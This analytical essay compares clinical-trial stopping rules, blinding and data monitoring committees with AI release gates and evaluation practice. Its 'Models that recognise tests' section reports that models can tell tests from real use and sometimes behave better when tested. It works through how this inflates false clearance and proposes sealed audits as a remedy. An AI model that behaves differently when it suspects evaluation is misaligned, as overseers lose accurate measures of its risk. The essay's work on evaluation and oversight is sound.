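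CAST's investigators left harm out of their statistical plan because hardly anyone expected it. They also reasonably treated extra heartbeats as a surrogate, a measurement used in place of the outcome people care about. The drugs reduced extra heartbeats but killed patients. AI developers also rely on surrogates when they use refusal rates on test questions to estimate harm to people. A developer could reduce harmful answers to its test questions and still release a more dangerous model.

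### Futility rules and aducanumab

A futility rule adds a lower boundary, and the committee recommends stopping if the results fall below it at an interim look. The depression trial whose early look changed its alpha threshold ended this way. *A gentle introduction to group sequential design* gives the trial's futility limit as a one-sided p-value of 0.59, which a small trend in the wrong direction would reach. The observed value was 0.77.

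With a binding futility rule, the committee must stop the trial when the results cross the lower boundary. This stops some trials of ineffective drugs that would have passed the final test by chance, so the statistician can make that test slightly easier to pass without raising the total alpha. Suppose a trial has one interim look, halfway through, stops unless Z is above 1, and uses a one-sided alpha of 2.5%. With a binding rule, the final critical value can fall from 1.96 to about 1.85. But if the committee ignores the rule and continues, the true false positive rate is 3.2%.

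A non-binding rule avoids this problem because the statistician calculates alpha as if the lower boundary did not exist. The committee can then override the rule without raising the type I error rate above its limit. This makes the final test slightly stricter. Regulators generally expect a non-binding rule in the large trials on which approval depends, which makes sense given how often committees use their own judgement.

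The trials of aducanumab show how a futility decision can go wrong. Aducanumab is an antibody that clears amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's disease. Its maker, Biogen, ran two trials of identical design, EMERGE and ENGAGE. The plan was to call both futile if conditional power, the chance of a significant final result, was below 20% for every dose in both trials. Statisticians calculated conditional power when about half the patients had had time to finish. They forecast the remaining results by pooling the two trials, assuming the drug would work about equally well in both. Every figure was below 20%, and Biogen stopped the trials in March 2019.

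Six months later, Biogen announced that the forecast had been wrong, according to *Lessons Learned from Approval of Aducanumab for Alzheimer's Disease*. With the data that had arrived before the stop, high-dose patients in EMERGE had worsened by 1.35 points on a scale of impairment, compared with 1.74 on placebo (p = 0.012). In ENGAGE, the high dose did no better than placebo. When Biogen recalculated conditional power from each trial's own data, the high dose had a 59% chance of success in EMERGE and none in ENGAGE. Without the pooling, the trials would not have met the futility criteria.

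Schneider (2022), in *ADUCANUMAB TRIALS EMERGE BUT DON'T ENGAGE*, rejected this argument. He argued that every analysis after a futility stop is post hoc (chosen after seeing the results), and that two identical trials with opposite results undermine each other. He also argued that EMERGE should have to meet the stricter threshold for an early stop. Biogen's plan specified an O'Brien-Fleming boundary for stopping early for benefit. Under that type of spending function, a p-value of 0.012 meets the boundary only if the trial has collected about two-thirds of its information. Schneider said the trials had collected about half, where the limit is 0.003.

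Reviewers at the FDA disagreed as well. *Avoiding future controversies in the Alzheimer's disease space* quotes a clinical review's description of the effect in EMERGE as "robust" and describes doubts in a statistical review about whether the trial was still adequate and well controlled. The FDA approved the drug in June 2021. Schneider points out that the agency used an accelerated route that requires only an effect on a surrogate, in this case amyloid.

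A non-binding rule would have controlled the type I error rate if Biogen had continued both trials to the planned end, but it could not validate a claim of success from trials that had stopped. The same applies to a developer that abandons a version as unlikely to pass, then goes back to the partial results and finds they look good enough. Going back to the results is an extra look, so the developer needs to have set aside some alpha for it.

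### How much early stopping exaggerates

Trials that stop early for benefit tend to give inflated estimates. In *Stopping Randomized Trials Early for Benefit and Estimation of Treatment Effects*, Bassler, Briel and colleagues (2010) matched 91 trials that had stopped early for benefit with 424 that had not, covering 63 medical questions. They compared relative risk, which is the rate of the bad outcome with treatment divided by the rate without it. On average, the relative risk in the trials that stopped early was 0.71 times that in the others. If the other trials found that a treatment cut deaths by 20%, the ones that stopped early would typically show a cut of 43%.

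The gap was largest in trials with fewer than 500 events, such as deaths or heart attacks. Once the researchers allowed for the number of events, having a formal stopping rule made no significant difference to its size. That fits the theory, because stopping boundaries don't correct the estimate.

In *Bias and Trials Stopped Early for Benefit* (2010), an exchange of letters, the statisticians Goodman, Berry and Wittes called the comparison unfair. They point out that trials stop early because their results are unusually good, so comparing them with the remaining trials guarantees a difference, even if the estimates are accurate on average across all trials. Bassler's team replied with a second comparison that included the early-stopped trials in the average. The ratio was then 0.85, which would make a 20% reduction look like 32%. This answers much of the objection, and 0.85 is probably the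 safer figure to remember.

An AI safety test is likely to fall at the bad end of this range, because failures are rare in any version worth releasing, so the decision rests on few or no failures. A developer who clears a version early should therefore not publish the observed failure rate as its best estimate of the true rate.

### Reversing the null hypothesis

The analogy's second premise is that stopping rules limit the error that matters. Bretz, Rantell and Koch, in *Development of the ICH E20 guideline on adaptive designs in clinical trials*, say that type I error control usually aims to limit false positive conclusions about efficacy. The sponsor has to provide enough evidence to reject the null hypothesis that the drug doesn't work.

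A developer could copy the form of this test and limit the wrong error. For example, it might set a 1% limit on the failure rate, take as its null hypothesis that a version is within that limit, and release the version unless a test finds significant evidence of a higher rate. Alpha would then limit the chance of blocking a safe version, but not the chance of releasing an unsafe one, which is a type II error in this test.

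The less a developer tests a version that fails too often, the more likely it is to be released. With 50 test requests, three failures would be significant at the 5% level. A version that fails 5% of the time, five times the limit, would have two failures or fewer, and so be released, 54% of the time. With only five requests, a single failure would be significant, but the same version would be released 77% of the time.

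The null hypothesis for a release gate must therefore be that the version is unsafe, as in the five-look example in the previous section. The developer needs enough evidence to reject that hypothesis, and alpha is the maximum chance of clearing an unsafe version. Fifty requests without a failure would prove very little, because a version with a failure rate exactly at the 1% limit has a 61% chance of producing that result.

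Drug trials already use a reversed null hypothesis when a new treatment only needs to be about as good as an old one, which it might be cheaper than or have fewer side effects than. In these noninferiority trials, the null hypothesis is that the new drug is worse than the old one by at least a set margin. Suppose the margin is two percentage points and 10% of patients die in each group. With 2,000 patients per group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference extends to 1.9 points, so the new drug passes. With 1,000 per group, it extends to 2.6 points, so the drug does not pass even though the death rates are the same.

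Careless work in a noninferiority trial, such as missed doses or unreliable measurements, can hide a new drug's real disadvantage and help it pass. In an ordinary trial, the same carelessness tends to hide a real benefit, which hurts the sponsor. A release gate shares the noninferiority trial's weakness, because it becomes easier to pass if the test requests are too gentle or the graders miss failures. If graders miss half of the failures, a version that fails 1% of the time appears to fail 0.5% of the time. Reversing the null hypothesis gives the developer a reason to run more tests, but not harder ones.

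### The 299-trial test

The simplest gate allows no failures. If a version fails each independent trial with probability p, its chance of passing all n trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. To keep the chance of clearing a version whose failure rate is at a 1% limit to no more than 5%, the developer needs 0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which requires at least 299 trials. A limit of 0.1% requires at least 2,995.

Requiring a perfect score can hold back a good version. A version with a true failure rate of 0.1%, a tenth of the limit, gets through 299 trials without a failure only about 74% of the time, so the developer would wrongly hold it back about 26% of the time. A longer test that allows one or two failures would make this mistake less often.

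| Trials | Failures allowed | Chance of passing: true rate 1% | True rate 0.5% | True rate 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 5% | 22% | 74% |
| 473 | 1 | 5% | 32% | 92% |
| 628 | 2 | 5% | 39% | 97% |

The developer has to pick a row before testing starts. If it runs 299 trials and extends the test to 473 if it sees one failure, a version at the 1% limit has a 7.6% chance of passing at one of those two points. This is the same problem as repeated looks, and retraining a version after a failure and testing it again adds to it.

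### Harms too rare to sample

If a model completes n trials without a failure, a developer can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below roughly 3/n. Showing that the rate is below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure, and showing that it is below one in a billion takes about three billion. If ten million people ask a model for something risky, a failure rate of one in a million still means about ten failures. That may be tolerable if the failures are rude answers, but not if they are working instructions for a biological weapon.

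The calculation also assumes that test requests resemble real ones, but attackers choose their requests deliberately and try again after a refusal. If each attempt has a 0.1% chance of getting past the safeguards, an attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. An attacker who learns from each refusal may need far fewer attempts.

No feasible sample can put a useful bound on such harms, so a developer has to judge them from capabilities and safeguards. It can test whether the model, with refusals removed, could give serious help with a weapon at all. Capabilities are easier to sample than catastrophes because a model that has a skill will usually show it in many of its attempts. If the model may be capable enough to be dangerous, the developer has to show that its safeguards would stop a determined attacker. Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1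 roughly followed this pattern.

The reversed null hypothesis still makes sense as a burden of proof, meaning that the developer should assume the model is dangerous until the evidence shows otherwise. But the conclusion is an expert judgement, so attaching "95% confidence" to it would be misleading. The second premise therefore holds for common, measurable failures if the developer reverses the null hypothesis, but for catastrophic failures the statistical rule offers little beyond this burden of proof.

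### Tests that miss the same flaw

Two checks that each miss 1% of dangerous requests together miss one in 10,000 only if they fail independently. A request written to fool one may well fool the other, so several layers of testing may not solve the problem of rare harms.

*The Price of Correlated Tests* (Pollanen, 2026) calculates how this affects release gates. The main calculations assume a pool of 1,000 unacceptable AI models and 10 acceptable ones. An unacceptable model has a 30% chance of passing each test, and an acceptable one has a 5% chance of failing it. The target is for 99% of the models that clear the gate to be acceptable.

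If the tests are independent, eight are enough when a model must pass them all. An unacceptable model passes all eight with probability 0.3⁸, or about 0.00007, so on average 0.07 of the 1,000 pass. An acceptable model passes with probability 0.95⁸, or 66%, so on average about 6.6 of the ten pass. To add correlation, Pollanen gives each model a hidden score that affects all its results. For an unacceptable model, the score represents how hard its flaw is for the tests to detect. The more the results depend on this score, the less each extra test adds.

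| Correlation between tests | Tests needed, all of which a model must pass | Acceptable models kept |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 66% |
| 0.1 | 13 | 56% |
| 0.3 | 74 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 5,182 | 10% |

Pollanen calculated these figures from assumed error rates and did not measure any company's release process. A developer with fewer bad candidates or better tests would need fewer tests. But the direction of the result is believable, and a wrong guess about the correlation can cause a large error. In another of Pollanen's examples, a team has 500 versions, 10 of them acceptable, and 12 tests. It assumes a correlation of 0.2 and expects 94% of the versions that pass every test to be acceptable. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the expected share is 62%.

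An alpha of 5%, taken as the false clearance rate, means that 5% of unsafe versions pass. Readers are likely to misread it as meaning that 5% of passing versions are unsafe. In a pool of 1,000 unsafe versions and 10 safe ones, a gate with that rate would clear about 50 unsafe versions and at most 10 safe ones, so most of the versions it cleared would be unsafe.

Pollanen shows how a developer could check a gate without assuming a particular form of correlation, by running it on versions known to be good or bad. For the 99% target, with a shortlist of 20 possible gates and at least 30% of good versions surviving, this would take about 221,000 known bad versions, even if none of them got through. Few developers could collect nearly that many. A more practical step is to choose tests that detect a flaw in different ways, and to check how often known bad versions pass several of them together.

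### The cost of delay

Strict stopping rules hold back good treatments as well as bad ones. In their reply to Bassler's team, Korn, Freidlin and Mooney argue that ending a successful cancer trial early gets the treatment to patients sooner, and that for deadly diseases this outweighs not knowing exactly how well it works. They cite an oesophageal cancer trial that stopped assigning patients to treatments after 90 people. After three years, 30% of those on the combined treatment were alive, compared with none in the comparison group. Ellenberg, DeMets and Fleming add that statisticians can correct an inflated estimate afterwards, so a modest bias is a poor reason to keep patients on a clearly worse treatment.

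Bassler's team replied that stopping early is hard to justify when there have been few events and doctors need an accurate estimate, for example because other treatments exist or the new one has serious side effects. By that standard, stopping early could still be justified in cases like the oesophageal trial, where the difference was enormous and the alternative was death.

The objection also applies to AI. A model that is better at diagnosing disease or finding security flaws does no good while it waits for another round of tests. If it also fixes a dangerous fault in the current version, delay leaves users with the fault. In that case the developer should compare the new version with the current one, as a noninferiority trial would, as well as with a fixed limit.

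The acceptable delay depends on how much damage each mistake would do. Suppose releasing an unsafe version would do 100 times as much damage as delaying a safe one for another round of tests. If more testing would reliably settle the question, waiting is better whenever the chance that the version is unsafe is above about 1%. If the damage would be only twice as great, waiting is better only when that chance is above 33%. So a release gate for biological weapons risk should be much stricter than one for bad restaurant advice, and there is no reason for both to use 5%.

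Developers can also reduce wrongful delays without accepting more false clearances by running more trials. Moving from the 299-trial test to the 628-trial one cuts the chance of holding back a version with a 0.1% failure rate from 26% to 3%, while a version at the 1% limit still has only a 5% chance of passing. A drug company would have to recruit hundreds more patients for a similar improvement, whereas an AI developer with automated tests may need only a few more hours of computing.

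## Keeping interim results confidential

The calculations behind a stopping boundary assume that nobody uses the early results to bias the rest of the trial. A sponsor who knows that a drug is narrowly missing its target could choose a different main outcome, or stop enrolling a group of patients who are doing badly, and either change could produce a false positive. Trials guard against this by limiting who knows what. People often call all of these limits "blinding", though they are three different precautions.

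### Patients, sponsors and coded labels

Blinding patients and doctors protects the measurements. It keeps doctors' hopes from influencing their assessments, and patients may drop out or describe their symptoms differently if they know they are taking a placebo.

Keeping the sponsor from seeing results by treatment arm protects decisions about the trial. Over several years, a sponsor may have good reasons to change the plan, such as a new diagnostic test or a shortage of money. The FDA warns that if the sponsor's staff have seen the interim comparison, it may influence the change in a way that nobody can measure or correct. The agency even worries that facial expressions and body language could reveal the results. Interim results should stay confidential even when doctors know what their own patients are taking, because they still don't know the totals across all hospitals. Committees therefore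 often receive a report in two parts. The sponsor may read the open part, which covers matters such as enrolment and dropouts, but only the committee and its statistician see the results by arm.

Some trials label the groups with codes so that even the committee does not know, at least at first, which is which. The board of the heart-rhythm trial CAST began this way, with groups X and Y. Supporters hope that coding makes members more objective and limits the damage from a leak. But the FDA recommends that committees know the groups' identities, because a gap large enough to stop a trial for harm may be too small to stop it for benefit. Side effects can also reveal which group received the drug. To prevent that, a statistician would have to use different group codes for side effects and benefits, and the committee could then no longer weigh one against the other. A common compromise is to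 print the report with codes and send the key separately.

Labeling the treatment arms A and B does not make interim results safe to show the sponsor. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance treats any comparison of the two arms as unblinded, whether or not the reader knows which arm received the drug.

An AI developer could copy all three precautions by not telling users and graders which version produced an answer, keeping evaluation results from the training team, and giving an outside reviewer results labelled only "version A" and "version B". The analogy's third premise, that people who can change the product do not see the interim results, applies to the training team.

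### The LIGHT trial

Naltrexone-bupropion (Contrave) is a weight-loss drug. Earlier trials had found small increases in blood pressure and heart rate, so the FDA told the drug's maker, Orexigen, to test whether it harmed the heart. *Effect of Naltrexone-Bupropion on Major Adverse Cardiovascular Events* (Nissen, Wolski and colleagues, 2016) describes the resulting trial, LIGHT. It compared the drug with a placebo in 8,910 overweight or obese patients at increased cardiovascular risk. The researchers counted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths.

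LIGHT was a noninferiority trial with two margins, both expressed as hazard ratios (the rate of these events on the drug divided by the rate on placebo). Before approval, an analysis at about a quarter of the planned 378 events had to rule out a ratio of 2.0, or a doubling of the risk. The trial would then continue, possibly with the drug already on sale, until it could rule out 1.4. For this to work, the early figures had to stay secret for years. The plan gave them only to a small team at Orexigen that would prepare the application for approval and have no further part in the trial.

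In November 2013 the monitoring committee gave Orexigen the first result, 59 events on placebo and 35 on the drug. That ruled out a doubling of risk and suggested a 41% reduction, but the evidence for the reduction was much weaker. The difference corresponds to a Z of about 2.5, and an O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function would require about 4.3 so early in a trial. The cardiovascular deaths, 19 on placebo and 5 on the drug, were another reason for doubt, because almost all of that gap came from patients who had stopped taking their pills.

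Orexigen shared the figures with more than 100 people inside and outside the company, according to NEJM's *Diet Drug Study Crashes and Burns in the Wake of Leaked Results* (2015). The FDA approved the drug in September 2014, but said publicly that far too many people had seen the results and that LIGHT could no longer be used to rule out the 1.4 margin. The figures became public in March 2015 through an Orexigen patent, which claimed a method of reducing cardiovascular risk. News reports presented them as evidence that the drug protected the heart.

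That same month, the committee's statisticians finished the second planned analysis.

| Share of planned events | Total events: placebo | Total events: drug | New events: placebo | New events: drug | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 59 | 35 | 59 | 35 | 0.59 |
| 50% | 102 | 90 | 43 | 55 | 0.88 |
| 64% (end of trial) | 124 | 119 | 22 | 29 | 0.95 |

After the first analysis, the drug group had 84 events and the placebo group had 65. Nissen, who chaired the trial, told NEJM that nobody could be sure whether the early result had been luck or the drug was harmful over longer periods.

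The trial's academic leaders decided that the disclosure had made it impossible to finish the study as planned. The drug was on sale, so a patient who suspected their pills were a placebo could read about a 41% reduction and ask a doctor to prescribe the drug. In May 2015 the leaders recommended ending the trial, and Orexigen and its partner Takeda agreed. The companies left the second analysis out of their announcement, so the leaders published it themselves. They feared people were taking the drug in the mistaken belief that it would protect their hearts.

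Nissen and colleagues could rule out a doubling of cardiovascular risk, but could not conclude that the drug met the stricter margin. They expected a replacement trial to take at least three or four years. In an editorial quoted by AJMC, Sharfstein and Psaty warned that repeated breaches might force the FDA to demand full safety studies before approval, which would end the arrangement that had let Orexigen sell its drug early.

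### AstraZeneca and its monitoring board

Sponsors can also mislead people by choosing which results to announce. AstraZeneca tested its COVID-19 vaccine in a trial of 32,449 people in the United States, Peru and Chile. On 22 March 2021 it announced an efficacy of 79%, meaning the vaccine had cut the rate of symptomatic illness by that much compared with placebo. AstraZeneca's *AZD1222 US Phase III trial met primary efficacy endpoint in preventing COVID-19* (2021) reports that this figure came from an interim analysis of 141 cases, using data up to 17 February.

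The monitoring board had already seen another month of data. Nation Thailand's *AstraZeneca used 'outdated and potentially misleading' data* (2021) reports that the board had considered the 79% figure unstable because many possible cases still needed review. By 16 March the estimate was 75%, and the 33 cases not yet reviewed could have lowered it to 69%. On the night of the announcement, the board wrote to AstraZeneca that the company had chosen the most favourable data over the most recent and complete.

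The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases, a US government body that supported the trial, made the board's concern public within hours. AstraZeneca replied that the trial plan had specified the interim analysis and that a preliminary review of the newer data was consistent with the interim results, according to CIDRAP's *Officials reexamining AstraZeneca COVID vaccine data*. Within three days, the company published its main analysis in *AZD1222 US Phase III Primary Analysis Confirms Safety and Efficacy* (2021). Efficacy was 76% based on 190 cases, with a confidence interval from 68% to 82% and 14 possible cases still to review.

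AstraZeneca was right that the newer data would support its conclusion, and the final estimate was much closer to 79% than to the board's worst case. But the board's complaint about the announcement was reasonable, because an interim analysis can follow its plan exactly and still be a poor choice for a headline when a fuller one is nearly ready. The company had done something similar before. *AstraZeneca's U.S. trial results debacle further widens its credibility gap* (Kahn, 2021) describes an earlier announcement of 70.4% efficacy, which was an average of 62.1% among people who had received the planned doses and about 90% in a smaller group whose first dose had been halved.

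An AI developer that has tested several snapshots with several sets of instructions has even more results to choose from. It could avoid the same suspicion by naming in advance which version and test it will report, and by publishing any newer results alongside.

### Results for development and results for release

Orexigen's staff could have changed the trial and what people believed about it in response to the early results, but not the drug. AI developers can change the product, and they often test it for that purpose. If an evaluation shows that a model helps with dangerous requests, the training team will want to see the requests and train the model to refuse them. The third premise, read literally, therefore does not describe normal AI development.

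It would be foolish to hide all test results from the engineers. But once they have used a test to improve a model, its results are weaker evidence that the model is safe. Suppose a model fails on 50 of 1,000 risky requests. The engineers train it on those failures, and it then fails on only 5 of the same 1,000. On 1,000 new requests of the same kind, it might still fail 30 times. Those 30 failures are a better guide to what users will encounter, because the drop from 50 to 5 mostly measures how well the engineers fixed the failures they had seen.

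A developer can keep two sets of test requests, one for development and one in reserve. Engineers may see everything about the development tests and run them as often as they like. The developer uses the reserved tests only to decide whether to release the version or widen access, and shares the results with the people making that decision but not with the training team. Machine-learning researchers already do something similar when they hold back a test set from training.

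Keeping the reserved results sealed would make the developer's work much harder. Engineers would learn that a version had failed but not which requests it had failed on, so they would have to find the fault with their own tests. Even knowing only that a version failed gives them some information, so a team that submitted many versions could gradually work out what passes the gate. The developer would then need new requests to replace the overused ones.

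Those requests can be expensive, especially if biologists or security experts have to write them, and the training team could not use them while they were in reserve. The developer could give them to the engineers after the decision, but it would then have to pay for another set.

Secrecy is also hard to arrange because the model normally runs on the developer's own computers, where logs can record every request. Outside testers would need a way to send requests that the training team cannot read. If employees run the tests, the developer would have to restrict access to the logs and record who opens them. LIGHT had a written plan for this kind of separation inside a company, but the results still reached more than 100 people. At a small developer, the same few people may train the model and approve its release, so only an outsider could keep the results from them.

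### Serious failures that engineers need to know about

Engineers could reasonably object that sealing results would delay repairs. If a reserved test shows that a model already in limited release gives working instructions for making a poison, hiding the result from the people who can fix the model would endanger the public to get a cleaner statistic.

Drug trials have separate channels for reporting harms. When a patient has a serious reaction that can be recognised on its own as a possible effect of the drug, such as a collapse in white blood cells, the sponsor must promptly notify the FDA, and can do so without learning which treatment the patient received. Other harms show up only when the trial's arms are compared. For example, doctors would attribute a few extra heart attacks among people with heart disease to chance. If the data monitoring committee sees such a pattern, it should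 alert the sponsor. The FDA's 2024 draft guidance also allows separate safety reviewers to see unblinded data about particular side effects, and suggests a firewall between them and the people running the trial.

AI testers could likewise immediately send engineers any failure above an agreed severity, with the full exchange, while keeping the overall failure rate confidential. They would then move the request that triggered the failure to the development set and test the repaired model on new requests.

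The alert channel would be much busier than in a drug trial, though, because a harmful answer plainly came from the model, while a heart attack may have nothing to do with the drug. If testers passed on every harmful answer, the engineers would soon see every failure in the reserved tests. The developer would therefore need to set a high threshold for alerts before testing began, so that instructions for making poison went straight to the engineers but a rude reply was reported only in the totals. Apart from these alerts, a developer could satisfy the third premise for its reserved tests, though not for its testing as a whole.

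### Models that recognise tests

Withholding interim results from staff does not prevent the model from detecting a test. A pill has the same chemistry whether or not anyone is measuring its effects, but a language model may behave differently when a request looks like a test. The scenario can be implausible, for example, or the opportunity to misbehave too convenient. If the model behaves better on such requests, the measured failure rate will be too low, and running more requests of the same kind will only make the developer more confident in the wrong number.

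In 2025 and 2026, system cards and outside evaluators reported that leading models could often tell tests from ordinary use, and sometimes wrote in their reasoning that they were probably being tested. In some experiments, models misbehaved more when researchers suppressed the internal activity associated with this recognition, though the effect varied with the model and the test. Counting written remarks probably understates how often models recognise tests, since a model can recognise one without mentioning it.

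The size of the resulting error depends on how many tests the model recognises and how much its behaviour improves. deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, worked through an example with a 5% limit on the failure rate, an alpha of 2.5% and 400 test requests. Under those rules a version passes if it has 11 failures or fewer. Let p be the true failure rate in real use, d the share of test requests that the model recognises, and ε the proportion by which its failure rate falls when it does. The measured failure rate is then, on average,

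p(1 − dε)

With ε at 0.6, a model that truly fails 6% of the time but recognises every test appears to fail 2.4% of the time. The table gives the chance of clearing each of three models that should be rejected.

| True failure rate | Recognises no tests | Recognises a quarter | Recognises half | Recognises three-quarters | Recognises all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 8.7% | 33.0% | 74.3% |
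| 8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.5% | 6.1% | 37.1% |
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 12.2% |

A developer who calculated alpha correctly would believe that none of these figures could exceed 2.5%.

### Sealed audits

deVadoss's proposed remedy is to take the test from real use, so that the model has no separate test to recognise. Before a period of use begins, an auditor randomly picks which requests to check, say 400 of the next 100,000. The auditor then publishes a cryptographic commitment to the list, a string of characters that hides the list but prevents the auditor from swapping in a different one later. The model answers all 100,000 requests as usual. Afterwards, graders judge the 400 chosen answers, and the auditor reveals the list so that others can check it against the commitment.

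The paper's proposition requires that the model's response to each request depend only on public information and what the model has observed so far, and that the commitment can't be read or changed until the auditor opens it. The model then cannot tell which requests are on the list, so it cannot behave better on them. The failure rate among the checked answers is therefore an unbiased estimate of the rate in real use, and the chance of clearing a version whose failure rate is at or above the limit is at most alpha. In the example, the chance of false clearance stays at the level in the "recognises no tests" column, however good the model is at spotting tests.

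The auditor can also use the same sample to score the evaluators. Suppose an evaluator predicted a failure rate of r. For each checked answer, the penalty is the squared difference between r and the outcome, which is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. The expected average penalty is p(1 − p) + (r − p)², where p is the true failure rate, so it is lowest when r equals p. If the auditor used recognisable tests instead, evaluators would score best by predicting the misleadingly low failure rate those tests produce.

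The guarantee also requires that graders can tell afterwards whether an answer was a failure, and that the model cannot detect their work while it is still choosing what to do. Graders must be independent of the developer, because a developer that controls the grading can corrupt the result no matter how well the auditor hides the list. deVadoss leaves open the problem that a model's own behaviour may change the requests people send it, so that later requests differ from those the auditor sampled.

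A sealed audit needs real users, so it can inform a decision to widen access but not the first release. Graders would have to read some of those users' conversations, which raises a privacy problem. A sample of 400 requests, like any feasible sample, would reveal little about rare catastrophic failures. The audit would also miss a model that behaved well throughout the audit period and badly after some later event.

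All the evidence so far is synthetic. deVadoss calculated the figures from assumed failure and recognition rates and tested no language model, so they illustrate the size of the problem under those assumptions but do not measure how often real models exploit it. The paper proposes a trial on a real software agent, using tasks that a program can grade. Researchers would deliberately leak signs of which tasks the auditor had chosen and compare the agent's failure rate with and without the leak. The proposal would fail this test if the two rates did not differ.

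## The independent committee and its power to stop

A data monitoring committee (DMC) can't order a sponsor to stop a trial, but sponsors usually follow its recommendations. The analogy's fourth premise is that an independent body could also get AI developers to heed a recommendation to stop, so it matters where the committee's influence comes from.

### Origins and current guidance

The 1967 proposal for formal committees became known as the Greenberg Report, after Bernard Greenberg, the statistician who chaired the advisory group that made it. The group advised the US National Heart Institute on trials that ran in many hospitals at once. Government agencies were the first to adopt such committees, for trials that aimed to prevent deaths or heart attacks.

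Drug companies adopted these committees much later, mostly from the 1990s. The FDA's 2006 guidance attributes this partly to more company trials measuring deaths and more having a government partner that insisted on a committee. Researchers had also become more aware that a badly run trial can produce a biased result, especially if it might stop early. Since then, committees have spread to trials in rare diseases and in newborn babies, and some now oversee a drug's whole development programme.

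In July 2026 the FDA's website listed the 2024 revision as a draft not in effect, so the 2006 guidance is still the current one. Neither binds sponsors, since "should" in FDA guidance means only that the agency recommends something. The two agree on most points, and the draft is stricter on a few.

### Members and their conflicts of interest

A committee may have as few as three members. Most are doctors who specialise in the disease, and at least one is a biostatistician who understands interim analysis. A trial with unusually high risks may add a medical ethicist. Some committees include a patient or a patient's close relative to represent people with the disease. That person should not be in the trial, because someone who knew the early results might stop taking the treatment.

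The sponsor or the trial's steering committee usually chooses the members, and the FDA wants whoever chooses them to check for conflicts of interest. Members should have no financial stake that the result could greatly affect. Apart from their fee for serving, they should have no continuing financial relationship with the sponsor, and the FDA's 2024 draft extends this to the sponsor's direct competitors. Doctors who enrol patients in the trial should not serve, since knowing the trend in the results might change whom they recruit. The FDA also warns against appointing people with strong views on the treatment, because they may find it hard to read the data fairly.

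These rules would exclude many leading specialists in a disease if applied too rigidly, because those specialists have often worked with the companies that make drugs for it. The FDA prefers to let the committee hear from the sponsor's experts while restricting what those experts can see and which meetings they can attend.

The FDA describes independence as a continuum and says that committees are rarely, if ever, fully independent, because the sponsor generally picks the members, sets their task and pays them. The rules mainly exclude people who would gain or lose from the trial's result.

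Sponsors have their own reasons to accept this arrangement. If they don't know the interim comparison, they can change their plans without arousing suspicion. It can also help a company avoid securities law problems, since employees can't trade shares on results they don't know.

### The charter

The committee works under a charter, a written set of rules that either the sponsor or the committee may draft and both must accept. The charter covers the meeting schedule, who may attend, who prepares the reports and who may read them. The 2024 draft adds many details, including how many members make a quorum, when the committee may call an extra meeting, and how it handles a member who sits on the committee of a competing trial.

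As with a stopping boundary, everyone should agree to the charter before the first interim analysis, and ideally before the first patient enrols. The FDA may ask for the charter in advance and read it alongside the trial protocol.

The draft says that a committee should not redesign the trial after seeing results by treatment arm, though it may still recommend changes for safety, such as a lower dose. It also calls for procedures for removing members or disbanding the committee, including telling the FDA why. Without such procedures, a sponsor could replace members because it disliked their advice.

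### Open and closed sessions

Meetings are usually divided like the committee's reports, into an open session and a closed one. The sponsor, investigators and FDA staff may attend the open session, where the sponsor can explain its plans or share news from other trials, and the committee can ask questions. Only the committee members and the statistician who prepared the analysis attend the closed session, where they compare the treatment arms. The committee may then meet the sponsor again to give its recommendation.

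That statistician prepares and presents the confidential analysis but is not a member of the committee, which has its own biostatistician with a vote. Choosing someone to prepare the analysis is hard because the statistician who designed the trial knows it best but usually also helps to run it. That person might then take part in decisions about the trial's size or main outcome while knowing which choice favours the drug.

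In 2006 the FDA said that letting the trial's own statistician both do the interim analyses and help manage the trial had mostly worked well. It still thought an outside statistician was safer, especially in a trial meant to settle whether a drug works, but admitted that one on contract to the sponsor might feel some of the same pressures as an employee. Another solution is for the trial's statistician to do the interim analyses but take no part in managing the trial.

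The committee keeps separate minutes for its open and closed sessions, and the closed minutes generally stay within the committee until the trial ends. After each meeting, the committee sends the sponsor a written report, which may be a single sentence recommending that the trial continue as designed. If it recommends a change, it should explain why while disclosing as little confidential data as possible. After the trial, the FDA can ask for the minutes and the exact data behind each interim analysis, so it can reconstruct what the committee knew at the time.

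### Why sponsors usually comply

The committee usually recommends continuing the trial, though it may suggest suspending enrolment until some uncertainty is resolved. The sponsor almost always makes the final decision, and the FDA says it will rarely, if ever, tell a sponsor what to decide.

One reason for a sponsor to follow the committee's advice is that the committee has seen the trial data and the sponsor has not. Suppose that 5% of trials involve a serious hidden harm, and that committees recommend stopping 80% of those trials and 2% of the rest. Out of 1,000 trials, they would recommend stopping 40 harmful ones and 19 others. A sponsor advised to stop, with no other information, should therefore raise its estimate of the chance of serious harm from 5% to 68%. To dispute the recommendation, the sponsor would have to look at the data, which could ruin the trial.

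A recommendation to stop for safety is also hard to keep secret. The sponsor must investigate the finding behind it and, if there is a reasonable possibility that the drug caused an unexpected rise in serious harm, report it to the FDA and all the trial's investigators. The institutional review boards, the ethics committees that oversee research at each hospital, also learn of the finding and can act on it for their own patients. The FDA can suspend the trial with a legal order called a clinical hold.

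A sponsor that overruled its own committee on safety would find that hard to explain when it later applied for FDA approval, and harder still in court if patients had died in the meantime. Publicity can also put pressure on a sponsor. When the monitoring board's objection to AstraZeneca's vaccine announcement became public, the company quickly published fuller figures.

The committee's influence depends heavily on the powers of others, such as regulators and hospitals, and on the sponsor not knowing the interim results. An AI developer could copy the charter, the closed sessions and the minutes and still easily ignore the committee if no regulator or hospital would hear about a recommendation to stop.

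### OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a model's release, a stronger formal power than any DMC has. OpenAI set up the committee in May 2024, with its chief executive, Sam Altman, as a member. In September 2024, in *An update on our safety & security practices*, the company made it an oversight committee of the board, without Altman and chaired by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. Company leaders would brief it on the safety evaluations of major models, and it could delay a release until they had dealt with its concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its agreement with California's attorney general kept the committee under the nonprofit parent and confirmed that it could halt a release.

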